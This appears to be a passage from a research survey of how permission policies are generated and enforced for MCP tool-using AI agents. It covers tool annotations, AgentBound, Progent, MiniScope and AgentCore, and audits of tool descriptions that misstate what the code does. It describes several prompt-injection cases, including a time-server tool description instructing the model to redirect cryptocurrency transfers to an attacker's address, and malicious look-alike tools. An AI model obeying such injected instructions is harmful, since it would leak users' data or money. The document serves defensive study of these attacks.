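For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) queried all 9,234 remote servers listed in the official registry in late July 2026. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Of these tools, 74.0% set at least one of the four hints and 61.7% set all four. Much of this coverage comes from one publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, which supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one.

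| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints set | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Declared destructive, and not read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row is the large publisher's template. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose it. They did not call any of the tools, so the template may still be accurate. Either way, it has a large effect on which tools approval rules let through. In the census, 52.8% of all tools combine `readOnlyHint: true` with some value of `destructiveHint`, and VS Code's rule would run all of these without asking. Without the one publisher, the share is 26.0%.

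Developers rarely declare their tools destructive. Only 3.1% of tools in the census carry that label, whereas Yao and colleagues classified 319 of 1,519 tools (about 21%) as destructive in the 40 repositories they examined completely. The samples and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many developers omit the label, but it suggests that a host that asked for approval only for tools declared destructive would miss most of the tools worth asking about.

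In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly drew 400 servers that run on the user's own machine and tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details. Only 195 started. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no annotations. In an earlier sample of 24 well-known servers, which Afsar had picked by hand and tested in the same way, the figure was 41.5%. Popular servers are better labelled, so studies that look only at them will overstate how often approval rules have annotations to use. The old Codex rule, under which a tool with no hints set needed no approval, would have let that 58.8% run without asking the user.

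Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A host that follows the specification's defaults would therefore ask for approval of every call to those 122 servers. If the document server were among them, a search would bring up the same prompt as a deletion. Its developer could end the prompts for all three tools by marking each one read-only, and the 44,227 fully annotated tools from one publisher show how easily a template can do that.

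## How are manifests and policies written automatically?

Annotations give a policy generator at most four true-or-false statements about a tool, but a generator can also use the server's source code, the user's request, the permissions an online service has already defined, or an administrator's instructions. Some cloud systems infer policies from usage logs. Each kind of evidence is relevant to a different set of permissions. For example, source code shows what a tool actually does (A), and a request shows what the user needs (N).

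### From source code to a manifest

AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, uses a server's code to generate a manifest of the capabilities the server needs. A container then restricts the server to those capabilities.

The manifest can use only a fixed vocabulary. To build it, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, broke each use into technical actions, and matched each action to the closest Android permission. They compared the result with the permission model of Apple's macOS, dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates. Finally they added some that desktop programs need, such as access to environment variables, the settings and secret keys that an operating system passes to a program. The vocabulary has 18 capabilities:

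| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read clipboard, write clipboard |

Getting from a code repository to a restricted server takes six steps.

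1. An AI agent running on GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation. It writes a short description and lists the capabilities the server needs, with a reason for each. Software rejects a draft that goes outside the vocabulary or leaves out a reason.
2. The agent starts again from scratch until there are five drafts, which differ because the model's output varies between runs.
3. A second agent, running on GPT-5, merges the drafts into one manifest and can consult the code while doing so. This mostly removes capabilities, such as screen capture, that some drafts listed without need.
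4. The server's developer reviews the manifest and distributes it with the server.
5. The user turns the general capabilities into concrete permissions. "Read files" becomes a particular folder, and "outgoing connections" becomes a particular address. The developer can fill in an address that never changes.
6. The container software Docker starts the server with only those resources. It attaches the approved folders, passes in the approved environment variables, and blocks connections to all but the approved addresses.

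A manifest for the document server might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Searches, converts and deletes the user's documents.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.delete",
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

The tool metadata left out the last entry. Because the generator read the code, the user would have to approve the conversion company's address before `convert_pdf` could upload anything. A user who thought the conversion was local would have a reason to ask about the address before approving it. But the manifest covers the whole server, so the three tools share one set of permissions. Once the user approves the address for `convert_pdf`, code in `search_docs` could send files there too.

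The design has some gaps. The generator ignores dependency files to keep large repositories within the model's context limit, so it may miss an upload made by a library. The container installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so the rules don't cover code that runs during installation. Docker can restrict files, environment variables and addresses individually, but it can only allow or block a device such as a camera entirely.

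The generator bases a server's permissions on what its code does. If the code copies the user's passwords, an accurate manifest will include permission to read them, and the only safeguard is a developer or user who reads the list and objects.

### How accurate are the manifests?

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a directory of about 6,000. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers and asked whether the listed capabilities were right and whether any were missing. Of the 96, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never replied. They report that 80.9% of the manifests are correct without changes, based on the 17 acceptances and four rejections. Even if those 21 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%, and maintainers who answer such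 messages may not be typical.

The objections the paper describes were about unnecessary permissions. One maintainer pointed out that the server called web services and never read local files. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to the ones the server uses. No maintainer reported a missing capability, which the paper counts as perfect recall. But a maintainer who replies "All seems correct!" may have checked only the items on the list, since spotting an omission requires thinking through the whole program.

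A second test did find omissions. Two of the researchers each spent eight hours writing manifests by hand for 24 servers, 48 in total. They then compared these with the generated manifests on 17 capabilities per server. Of the 816 entries, 29 differed. In 23 cases the generator had left out a capability that the researcher had included, and in the other six it had added one.

The generator agreed with the person on 787 of 816 entries, but most entries are easy to get right. Across the 296 servers, only outgoing connections, environment variables and reading files appear in more than half of the manifests. A typical server seems to need three or four of the 17 capabilities, so a blank manifest would have matched about four-fifths of the entries. Counting whole manifests is more informative, and there the generator matched the person exactly on 28 of the 48 servers and made one error on 14.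 Its worst result was four errors on one server.

The generator left out a capability about four times as often as it added one. This is reassuring for honest servers, because omissions are easier to notice than additions in a container.

### What the container blocked

To test enforcement, Bühler and colleagues first built a server that steals SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When file access was also restricted, it couldn't read the key.

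The next test used 14 servers from two public collections. Four were malicious or vulnerable versions of real servers, and ten came from a security training challenge. The container stopped the attacks by eight servers and some of those by a ninth, but the attacks by the other five got through.

One of the blocked attacks used an altered Google Maps server. Its code assembled an unfamiliar internet address from a list of numbers and sent requests there instead of to Google, but the container allowed connections only to Google's address. One successful attack came from a server that tells the time. Its tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which the agent made through a separate wallet server, to an address the attacker had chosen. The wallet server then contacted a permitted service. Another successful attack inserted commands into a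 database query on a server that needed database access to work. The other three successful attacks exploited how the model reads text or a flaw in the server's logic, without touching files or other system resources.

These results are better evidence about the container than about the generator. For the four altered servers, the researchers used manifests that the generator had written from the benign originals. They wrote the manifests for the SSH-key server and the ten challenge servers by hand. The Google Maps attack failed because the container enforced a manifest written for the benign version of the server.

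The experiment resembles one real situation, in which somebody tampers with a server after its manifest exists, but not the installation of a server that was malicious from the start, when the only code to read is the attacker's. Given the altered Google Maps code, the generator would probably have listed outgoing connections, as it did for the original, and protection would have depended on whether the user approved the strange address. The generator might even have listed that address as fixed. The experiment doesn't show which would have happened. A hostile repository could also contain text written to mislead the model that reads it.

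### Rules for a single request

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, then writes rules about which tools the task needs and with which arguments. A program checks every call against these rules. It applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try another approach.

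The request often lacks details that a tight policy needs. A user who asks for the text of last year's lease doesn't give the file's path, which the agent learns only from the search results. Progent therefore revises the policy as the agent works.

1. After a tool call, the language model sees the request, the tool definitions and the call, but not the result. It decides whether the result could justify a change. Withholding the result keeps injected instructions out of this decision.
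2. If a change may be justified, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set in advance.

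If C(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether C(P′) ⊆ C(P) for the proposed policy P′. It does this for each tool by searching for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. On the lease request, the policy might develop like this:

```text
start    allow search_docs  if query = "lease"
         allow convert_pdf  if path = any PDF

update   allow convert_pdf  if path = "leases/2025.pdf"
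         narrowing: takes effect automatically

update   allow delete_doc   if path = any document
         expansion: needs approval
```

An instruction hidden in the lease could cause the last update. Even if it fools the model that writes the policy, the solver will classify the change as an expansion. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, which the researchers call monotonic confinement. This property does not prevent the first policy from being too broad.

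Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed harmless read-only tools for every task, and they left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because a policy can't be used to distinguish one valid booking from another.

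To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion in these tests. The solver therefore did not affect which calls ran, and the improvement came from the language model's judgement of what each task required. On AgentDojo, the first policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed that policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The review took little work because only 6% of updates were expansions.

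Progent is designed on the assumption that tool results are hostile but the user's request and the tool definitions can be trusted. Results on Agent Security Bench show the risk of trusting tool definitions. Some of the benchmark's attacks try to get the agent to call a harmful tool, and most of Progent's failures involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks. For the document server, Progent could limit `convert_pdf` to the lease, which is better than allowing every file. It could not limit where the server's code sends the lease, and the model that writes the rules is given only the outdated description.

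### How much access does Progent leave open?

A low rate of successful attacks can mean that the policy blocked them or that the agent ignored them. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the two by checking whether a defence would allow calls that the agent never made. They built 3,551 candidate calls from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Some were necessary, and others used the wrong tool, file, recipient or amount. They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person.

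The table compares Progent, with two newer models writing its rules, against two reference policies that the researchers built from the correct solutions.

| Policy | Unnecessary access allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks the policy would allow, of 609 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 99 |
| Progent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% | 36 |
| Progent with Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 34 |
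| Correct tools, correct arguments | 0.2% | 1 |

Progent's rules on arguments clearly help, since even a perfect list of tool names allows roughly three times as much as Progent does. But Progent is still far from the exact policy. In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent and the user asks the agent to update the payment. The correct amount is 1,200, but Progent also allowed 0, 0.01 and 12,000.

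The table counts an attack as allowed if the policy permits every call the attack requires, whether or not an agent would attempt those calls. The 34 cases therefore don't contradict Progent's 1.0% attack success rate, but in some cases only the agent's own resistance would prevent the attacker from taking the user's money.

The updates help limit unnecessary access, which rose from 10.3% to 16.1% when Sharma and colleagues froze the first policy that Sonnet 5 wrote. The number of necessary calls allowed barely changed. Progent allowed every necessary call on 70 of the 92 tasks where the researchers could check this. Agents still completed 87.6% of the tasks with or without Progent, so they could evidently work around many of the refusals. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules, completion fell to 82.5%. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels behind these scores, and the rest depend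 on the rules that Sharma and colleagues used to construct the calls.

### Permissions that a service has already defined

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues against letting a language model decide what counts as least privilege, because the model isn't guaranteed to interpret the instruction correctly. MiniScope instead computes least privilege from permissions that online services already publish. Services such as Gmail and Slack use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. Each service defines named permissions, called scopes, that each cover a set of operations.

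MiniScope reads the service's public documentation to find which operations each scope allows, then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope goes above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Scope names don't reliably show this relationship. For example, according to Zhu and colleagues, Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't allow everything that `Mail.Read` does, although the names suggest it would.

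When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope has to find the smallest set of scopes that covers them. This is harder than looking up each call separately, because several scopes may allow the same operation. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each scope is either selected or not:

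```text
choose      x(s) = 1 to request scope s, or 0 to leave it out
minimise    the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes
subject to  every call in the plan has at least one
            selected scope that allows it
```

The penalty for choosing a scope depends on how many operations it allows. The user can refuse the chosen scopes or grant them once, for the session, or permanently. A checker then compares every call with the granted scopes before forwarding it. The checker holds the user's real credentials, so the agent can't bypass it.

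Whether the result is really the least privilege depends on the cost formula. Suppose one scope allows ten operations and another allows nine, with eight in common, so that together they allow 11. A third, broader scope allows those 11 and one more. If the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows, a plan that needs both narrow scopes would cost 19 with them and 12 with the broad scope. The solver would choose the broad scope, even though it allows an extra operation. Two sets of scopes could also cost the same while allowing different operations, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether its answer is unique.

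Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and asked language models to choose the scopes for each plan. Commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. Because MiniScope's answer was the reference, the test measures how well the models solve the same optimisation problem, but not whether the chosen scopes suit the user.

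The researchers used MiniScope to compare the permissions requested by connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services with those the connectors' tools needed. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete messages, although the interface described it as read-only.

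MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how freely they granted permanent access.

MiniScope treats the agent's model and the data that services return as untrusted. It relies on the user's approvals and assumes that each operation does what the service's documentation specifies, which is reasonable for Gmail but less so for a converter from an unknown developer. The researchers also had to record which of a service's operations each MCP tool uses, and an error there would produce the wrong scopes. If the document server kept its files in Google Drive, MiniScope could restrict it to reading them, but the hierarchy wouldn't include an upload to a conversion company because that isn't a Google Drive operation. Scopes also don't distinguish between arguments. Permission to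 send email covers every recipient, so an injected instruction that changes the recipient would pass MiniScope's check, though Progent's rules can block it.

### From an administrator's English to Cedar

In Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, the policy starts with an administrator. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made the platform's policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between agents and their tools checks each call against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. AWS's *Policy Overview* explains that the gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

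Administrators can write Cedar policies themselves or describe what they want in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the English option works.

1. The administrator writes a statement such as "Users may convert PDFs in the leases folder."
2. A language model translates it into Cedar.
3. A program builds a schema, a formal list of tools and their parameters, from the MCP tool descriptions. It rejects a rule that refers to a tool or parameter that doesn't exist.
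4. Cedar Analysis converts the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. It can prove that a rule allows everything, blocks everything, or contains conditions that no request can meet, such as requiring a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once.
5. Any errors guide a corrected draft.

For the statement about leases, the result might be:

```text
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
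  action == AgentCore::Action::"Docs__convert_pdf",
  resource
)
when { context.input.path like "leases/*" };
```

The first line inside the brackets specifies who may act, the second which tool they may call, and the third the gateway, which this rule does not restrict. The condition at the end restricts the argument. When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks the whole set and rejects it if, for example, one rule cancels another. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always block.

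The checks are better at catching malformed rules than rules that misstate what the administrator wanted. If an administrator asks for refunds of up to $500 and the model writes 5,000, the rule still passes because it names a real parameter and some requests satisfy it while others don't. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, a reference page for developers, therefore advises customers to review generated rules and try them first in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Drafts expire after seven days unless someone turns them into policies. AWS reports that its checks significantly improve the accuracy of generated rules but gives no figures.

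Of the four generators, AgentCore comes closest to the independent policy that proof-carrying and model-carrying code require. The administrator decides what to allow, and the tool metadata mainly supplies the names and parameters used to write the policy. The supplier can still influence the decision, because administrators also learn what a tool does from its description. An administrator who believes that `convert_pdf` works locally will see no harm in the rule above, and the gateway will enforce it even though the tool sends the leases to the conversion company.

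AgentCore now supports a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier events. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that can require an approval before a transfer or stop a tool after a certain number of calls. Once the agent has opened a confidential file, a rule could block every tool that sends data out, but the administrator writing it would first have to know that `convert_pdf` is one of those tools.

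### The four generators compared

The published results can't be used to rank the generators because the studies measured different things. Bühler and colleagues measured agreement with people; Shi, He and colleagues measured successful attacks; and Zhu and colleagues measured distance from a computed optimum. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and recommends counting wrongly blocked calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The last column of the table compares how the generators handle the same action, the upload by `convert_pdf`.

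| System | What the generator reads | What it writes | What enforces it | What it takes on trust | Effect on the upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | The server's code and documentation | A list of capabilities for the whole server, to which the user adds folders and addresses | A container around the server | That the code's needs are legitimate, unless a person objects | Asks the user to approve the company's address |
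| Progent | The user's request, tool definitions and, later, tool results | Rules on tools and their arguments for one task | A check before each call | The request and the tool definitions | Limits it to the lease but doesn't prevent it |
| MiniScope | A service's documentation and the agent's plan | A set of OAuth scopes | A check before each call | The service's documentation and the user's approvals | None, because no scope covers it |
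| AgentCore | An administrator's instructions and tool definitions | Cedar rules on users, tools and arguments | A gateway between agent and tools | The administrator's knowledge of the tools | Allows it if the administrator permits the tool |

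## How accurate are tool descriptions in practice?

Progent and AgentCore generate their rules from tool definitions without checking those definitions against the code, so any error in a definition ends up in the policy. Shi and colleagues have made the most detailed measurement of how often such errors occur. In a study reported in June 2026, they examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python for mismatches, accidental or deliberate, between a tool's description and its code.

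### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues separate a tool's functionality (Φ), which is the job it performs, from its effects (Ψ), which are the changes and data flows it causes along the way. Each has a claimed version, which a reader would infer from the tool's name, input schema and description, and an actual version, which depends on the code. A tool is inconsistent if:

```text
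Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act    or    Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

A description counts as inaccurate if it misstates the tool's job or omits one of the tool's effects. Warning of an effect the tool never has doesn't count as an inaccuracy. The definition doesn't cover annotations.

There are seven subtypes. The examples here are all variations on a file-search tool.

| Kind | Subtype | Description | What the code does |
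|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Undeclared | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage too |
| Functionality | Overclaimed | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Functionality | Misclaimed | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Functionality | Ambiguous | Process local files | Searches them by name |
| Side effect | Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
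| Side effect | State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every user of the machine |
| Side effect | Data leakage | Search local files by name | Uploads the search term to an outside server |

A tool can belong to more than one subtype. The document server's `convert_pdf` leaks data because it uploads the lease, and it also overclaims because its description includes a local conversion that it doesn't perform. Shi and colleagues assigned each tool to one primary subtype when calculating their totals.

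### How DCIChecker works

To find these mismatches, the researchers built DCIChecker, which reads a server's code without running it.

1. It looks for the common ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts each tool's name, schema and description.
2. Starting from the function that handles the call, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and gathers their code. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, with their arguments where it can work them out.
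3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the description and the code and judges whether they are consistent.
4. In a separate prompt, the model receives the same material and judges whether they are inconsistent.
5. If the two answers differ, even if only on the subtype, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

Both questions are necessary because the model tends to give the answer that each one suggests. On 400 hand-checked tools, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The two questions produced conflicting answers for 38% of the tools.

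DCIChecker doesn't analyze the code of outside libraries, so the model can detect that a tool calls a library but may miss an upload that happens inside that library.

### What the checker found

Of the 19,200 tools, 17,030 had a usable description to compare with their code. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of these (11.2%) as inconsistent. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of all the servers.

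The other 2,170 tools, 11.3% of the total, had no description. The Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so a developer who leaves out the comment may publish a blank description without realising it. A policy generator would then have only the tool's name and arguments to work from. Blank descriptions may be less common among servers that people actually run. Afsar found only seven among 2,766 tools on servers that started successfully. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a 2026 study of popular servers, found none among 1,856 tools.

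Nobody has published a comparable check of annotations. Trofimov and Novikov note that such a check would require analysing the code. The closest figure is the 5.4% from Yao and colleagues, which covers only destructive tools.

### Which mismatches affect permissions?

Overclaiming is the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. It mostly causes failed tasks or wasted calls, because an agent picks a tool for something the tool can't do. The declared permissions (D) include actions that are missing from the actual ones (A). This doesn't weaken an approval rule, but a sandbox built from the description might grant access that the code doesn't use, such as a network connection for a cloud search that the developer never implemented.

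Undeclared side effects are the opposite error: actions in A that are missing from D. They are the primary subtype in 24.8% of cases, which is about 470 tools or 2.8% of the audited pairs. Some are minor, such as leaving temporary files behind. But the figure also leaves out tools with undeclared or misclaimed functionality, which can do things that a policy's author never considered. Excluding only the overclaimed tools leaves 7.2% of the pairs, including some whose descriptions are merely vague. The share of tools whose mismatch could mislead a permission policy is therefore probably between 3% and 7%.

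One real case closely resembles `convert_pdf`. The tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that reads text from images), and its code uploads the file to an external service. Shi and colleagues read the description as a promise of local conversion. Strictly, "local" describes only the file, so the developer could defend the description as accurate. A permission generator that interpreted it as the researchers did would still let the tool run without restrictions on private documents.

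Another tool submits orders to a trading exchange called MAX. According to its description, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. This is worse for a policy than having no description, because the generator could rely on it to leave confirmation to the server and skip the host's own prompt, so the user would never be asked.

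A third tool is described as only echoing a message, but it also adds a secret key from the server's environment variables to the reply. Blocking the server's network access wouldn't help, because the key reaches the model through the tool's ordinary output. The model could then pass it to any other tool. Withholding the environment variable from the server would prevent the leak, but nothing in the description suggests doing so.

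### How reliable is the checker?

To test DCIChecker, the researchers hand-checked a random sample of 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. They found eight false alarms and five misses. Precision, the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, was 96%. They report a recall, the share of inconsistent tools that the checker caught, of 97.5%.

The recall figure is too high for the full collection because half of the sampled tools were flagged, while DCIChecker flagged only 11.2% of all audited pairs. The sample had five misses among 200 passed tools, which would mean about 380 among all 15,123 that passed. With that correction, recall is about 83%, and the share of inconsistent tools rises from 11.2% to about 13%. Because the estimate is based on only five misses, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

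Shi and colleagues also ran five other programs on the 197 tools they had confirmed as inconsistent. One was MCPDiff, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Don't believe everything you read*. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield are security scanners for MCP, while Semgrep and Bandit look for dangerous patterns in ordinary code. A second test used mismatches that a language model had created by altering accurately described tools. The last column gives the results for the 40 that leaked data.

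| Program | Real inconsistent tools flagged, of 197 | Artificial data leaks flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 40 |
| MCPDiff | 90 | 38 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 5 |
| Bandit | 34 | 31 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 1 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 9 |

The middle column favours DCIChecker because the researchers used it to find 192 of the 197 tools. The other programs can't get the same credit for mismatches that only they would have caught. Shi and colleagues tested a version of MCPDiff that they had rebuilt from its published description. The comparison counts only hits, so Bandit's 31 data leaks may have come with many false alarms. Even so, the two dedicated MCP scanners performed poorly on the kind of mismatch that matters most for privacy, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a description is complete.

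### Do other studies agree?

Li and colleagues ran MCPDiff on 10,240 servers. The tool compares the features in a server's code with those in its README and manifest files, but doesn't count features that are documented but missing from the code. For 1,393 servers (13.6%), the documentation matched less than 80% of what the code did. Shi and colleagues' figure of 11.2% is close only by coincidence, since it counts individual tools with any mismatch, while the 13.6% counts servers with several omissions.

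A README also has a different audience from a tool definition. In one MCPDiff case, the documentation for a server that connects to the brokerage service Longport doesn't mention its functions for submitting and canceling orders. If the server offers these functions as tools, the host still receives a definition of each one, and a generator could restrict them. The omission mainly misleads the person who decides whether to install the server.

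In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for 18 kinds of fault in the tool descriptions of 10,831 servers, using the model GPT-4o-mini to compare descriptions with code. These are the faults most relevant to permissions:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Behaviour that the description leaves out | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
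| Behaviour that doesn't exist | 572 |

The paper labels its counts as servers in some places and as tools in others, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Incorrect parameter descriptions are a particular problem for policies that restrict arguments, such as Progent's and AgentCore's. Suppose the description of `convert_pdf` defines `path` as a single file, but the code also accepts a folder and converts everything in it. A rule that allows any path beginning with `leases/` would then permit a bulk upload, although its author meant to allow only one document at a time.

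Omissions outnumber overclaims in this study, contrary to what Shi and colleagues found. *SkillConsist* (2026) examined 633 agent skills and found more overclaims than omissions, with 218 promised behaviours that the skill didn't implement and 41 undeclared behaviours. It also found 183 contradictions. Which error is more common evidently depends on the collection and on how the researchers sort the cases.

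Mismatches were more frequent in skills than in MCP tools. They affected 319 of 633 skills in *SkillConsist* and 329 of 488 in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026). According to the second paper's title, a mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous when the skill runs.

A description can also be true but unhelpful. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well 856 tool descriptions were written and found that 56% failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. When a model wrote fuller versions, the share of tasks that agents completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps. The extra steps give developers a reason to keep descriptions short, which leaves little room to mention side effects.

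Better descriptions attract more use. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose among servers with identical functions, it chose the one with the best description 72% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. The model had no access to the code, so its choice depended on how well the descriptions read, and a dishonest developer can also write a description that reads well.

### What MCP servers can reach

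How much an incomplete description matters also depends on what the code can do. In an earlier paper, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), some of MCPDiff's developers searched the code of 2,562 servers from one marketplace for operations that use sensitive resources. Network operations appeared in 1,438 servers (56%) and system operations, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File operations appeared in 613 (24%) and low-level memory operations in 25 (1%).

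These figures show that more than half of all servers have code that can make network connections, so a generator shouldn't assume a tool works only locally just because its description doesn't mention the network. The figures don't show whether servers misuse what they contain or fail to disclose it.

The researchers also concluded that less popular servers carry more risk, because servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars accounted for most of the sensitive operations. But those servers made up 72% of the sample. Dividing the paper's counts by the number of servers in each group gives a different picture:

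| GitHub stars | Servers | Use the network | Use system operations | Use files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are more likely to use system operations and files, perhaps because they are larger programs with more features. They were also no better documented in the MCPDiff study, where documentation and code matched fully for 53% of servers with fewer than ten stars but only 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. Severe mismatches were rare in both groups. A user who installs only well-known servers may avoid the worst documentation but will probably give the agent access to more of the computer.

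### From one tool to many servers

An agent can call any tool on any connected server and pass data it read with one tool to another. Even with an error rate of only 3% per tool, a single undisclosed upload can therefore expose documents from every server the user has installed.

Suppose a user installs five servers with eight tools each, about the average in Shi and colleagues' collection. If 2.8% of tools have undeclared side effects, the user can expect 1.1 such tools among the 40. If the tools are independent, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.972⁴⁰, or about 68%.

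That calculation is wrong because the errors cluster on certain servers. Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, 8% of the total, had three or more inconsistent tools each and accounted for 60% of all cases. Servers with at least one inconsistent tool had 2.5 on average. If undeclared side effects cluster to the same degree, about 9% of servers have a tool with one, and the chance that at least one of the five servers does is about 39%. The expected number of such tools is still 1.1, but they are concentrated among fewer users.

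Multiplying probabilities across servers is safer than multiplying them across tools, but it still assumes that the user picks servers at random. If 35% of servers have some kind of inconsistent tool, a user who picks five at random has an 88% chance of getting at least one such server. Real users may install several servers from one developer, who probably makes the same mistakes in each.

Errors are easier to find because they cluster. About 78% of inconsistent tools were on a server with at least one other. On those servers, two-thirds of the cases belonged to the server's most common subtype, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared templates and habits. Someone who catches `convert_pdf` uploading a lease therefore has reason to check the code behind `search_docs` and `delete_doc` before trusting their descriptions.

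## What can a dishonest tool provider gain through its descriptions?

Most of the mismatches researchers have counted could be honest mistakes. A provider who wants to deceive can do more than leave an upload out of a description. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who controls all of a server's code and public documentation, and who may want to manipulate the model, the user, or both. The amount of damage depends on whom the provider misleads.

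### Three kinds of deception

The simplest deception is a false statement that a host or reviewer believes. Suppose the developer of `convert_pdf` knows about the upload and still describes the tool as local. The developer controls the description, the annotations and the documentation. The lie affects whether someone installs the server and whether the host lets the tool run without asking. A sandbox built from the declaration would still block the upload, but an approval rule built from the declaration would not.

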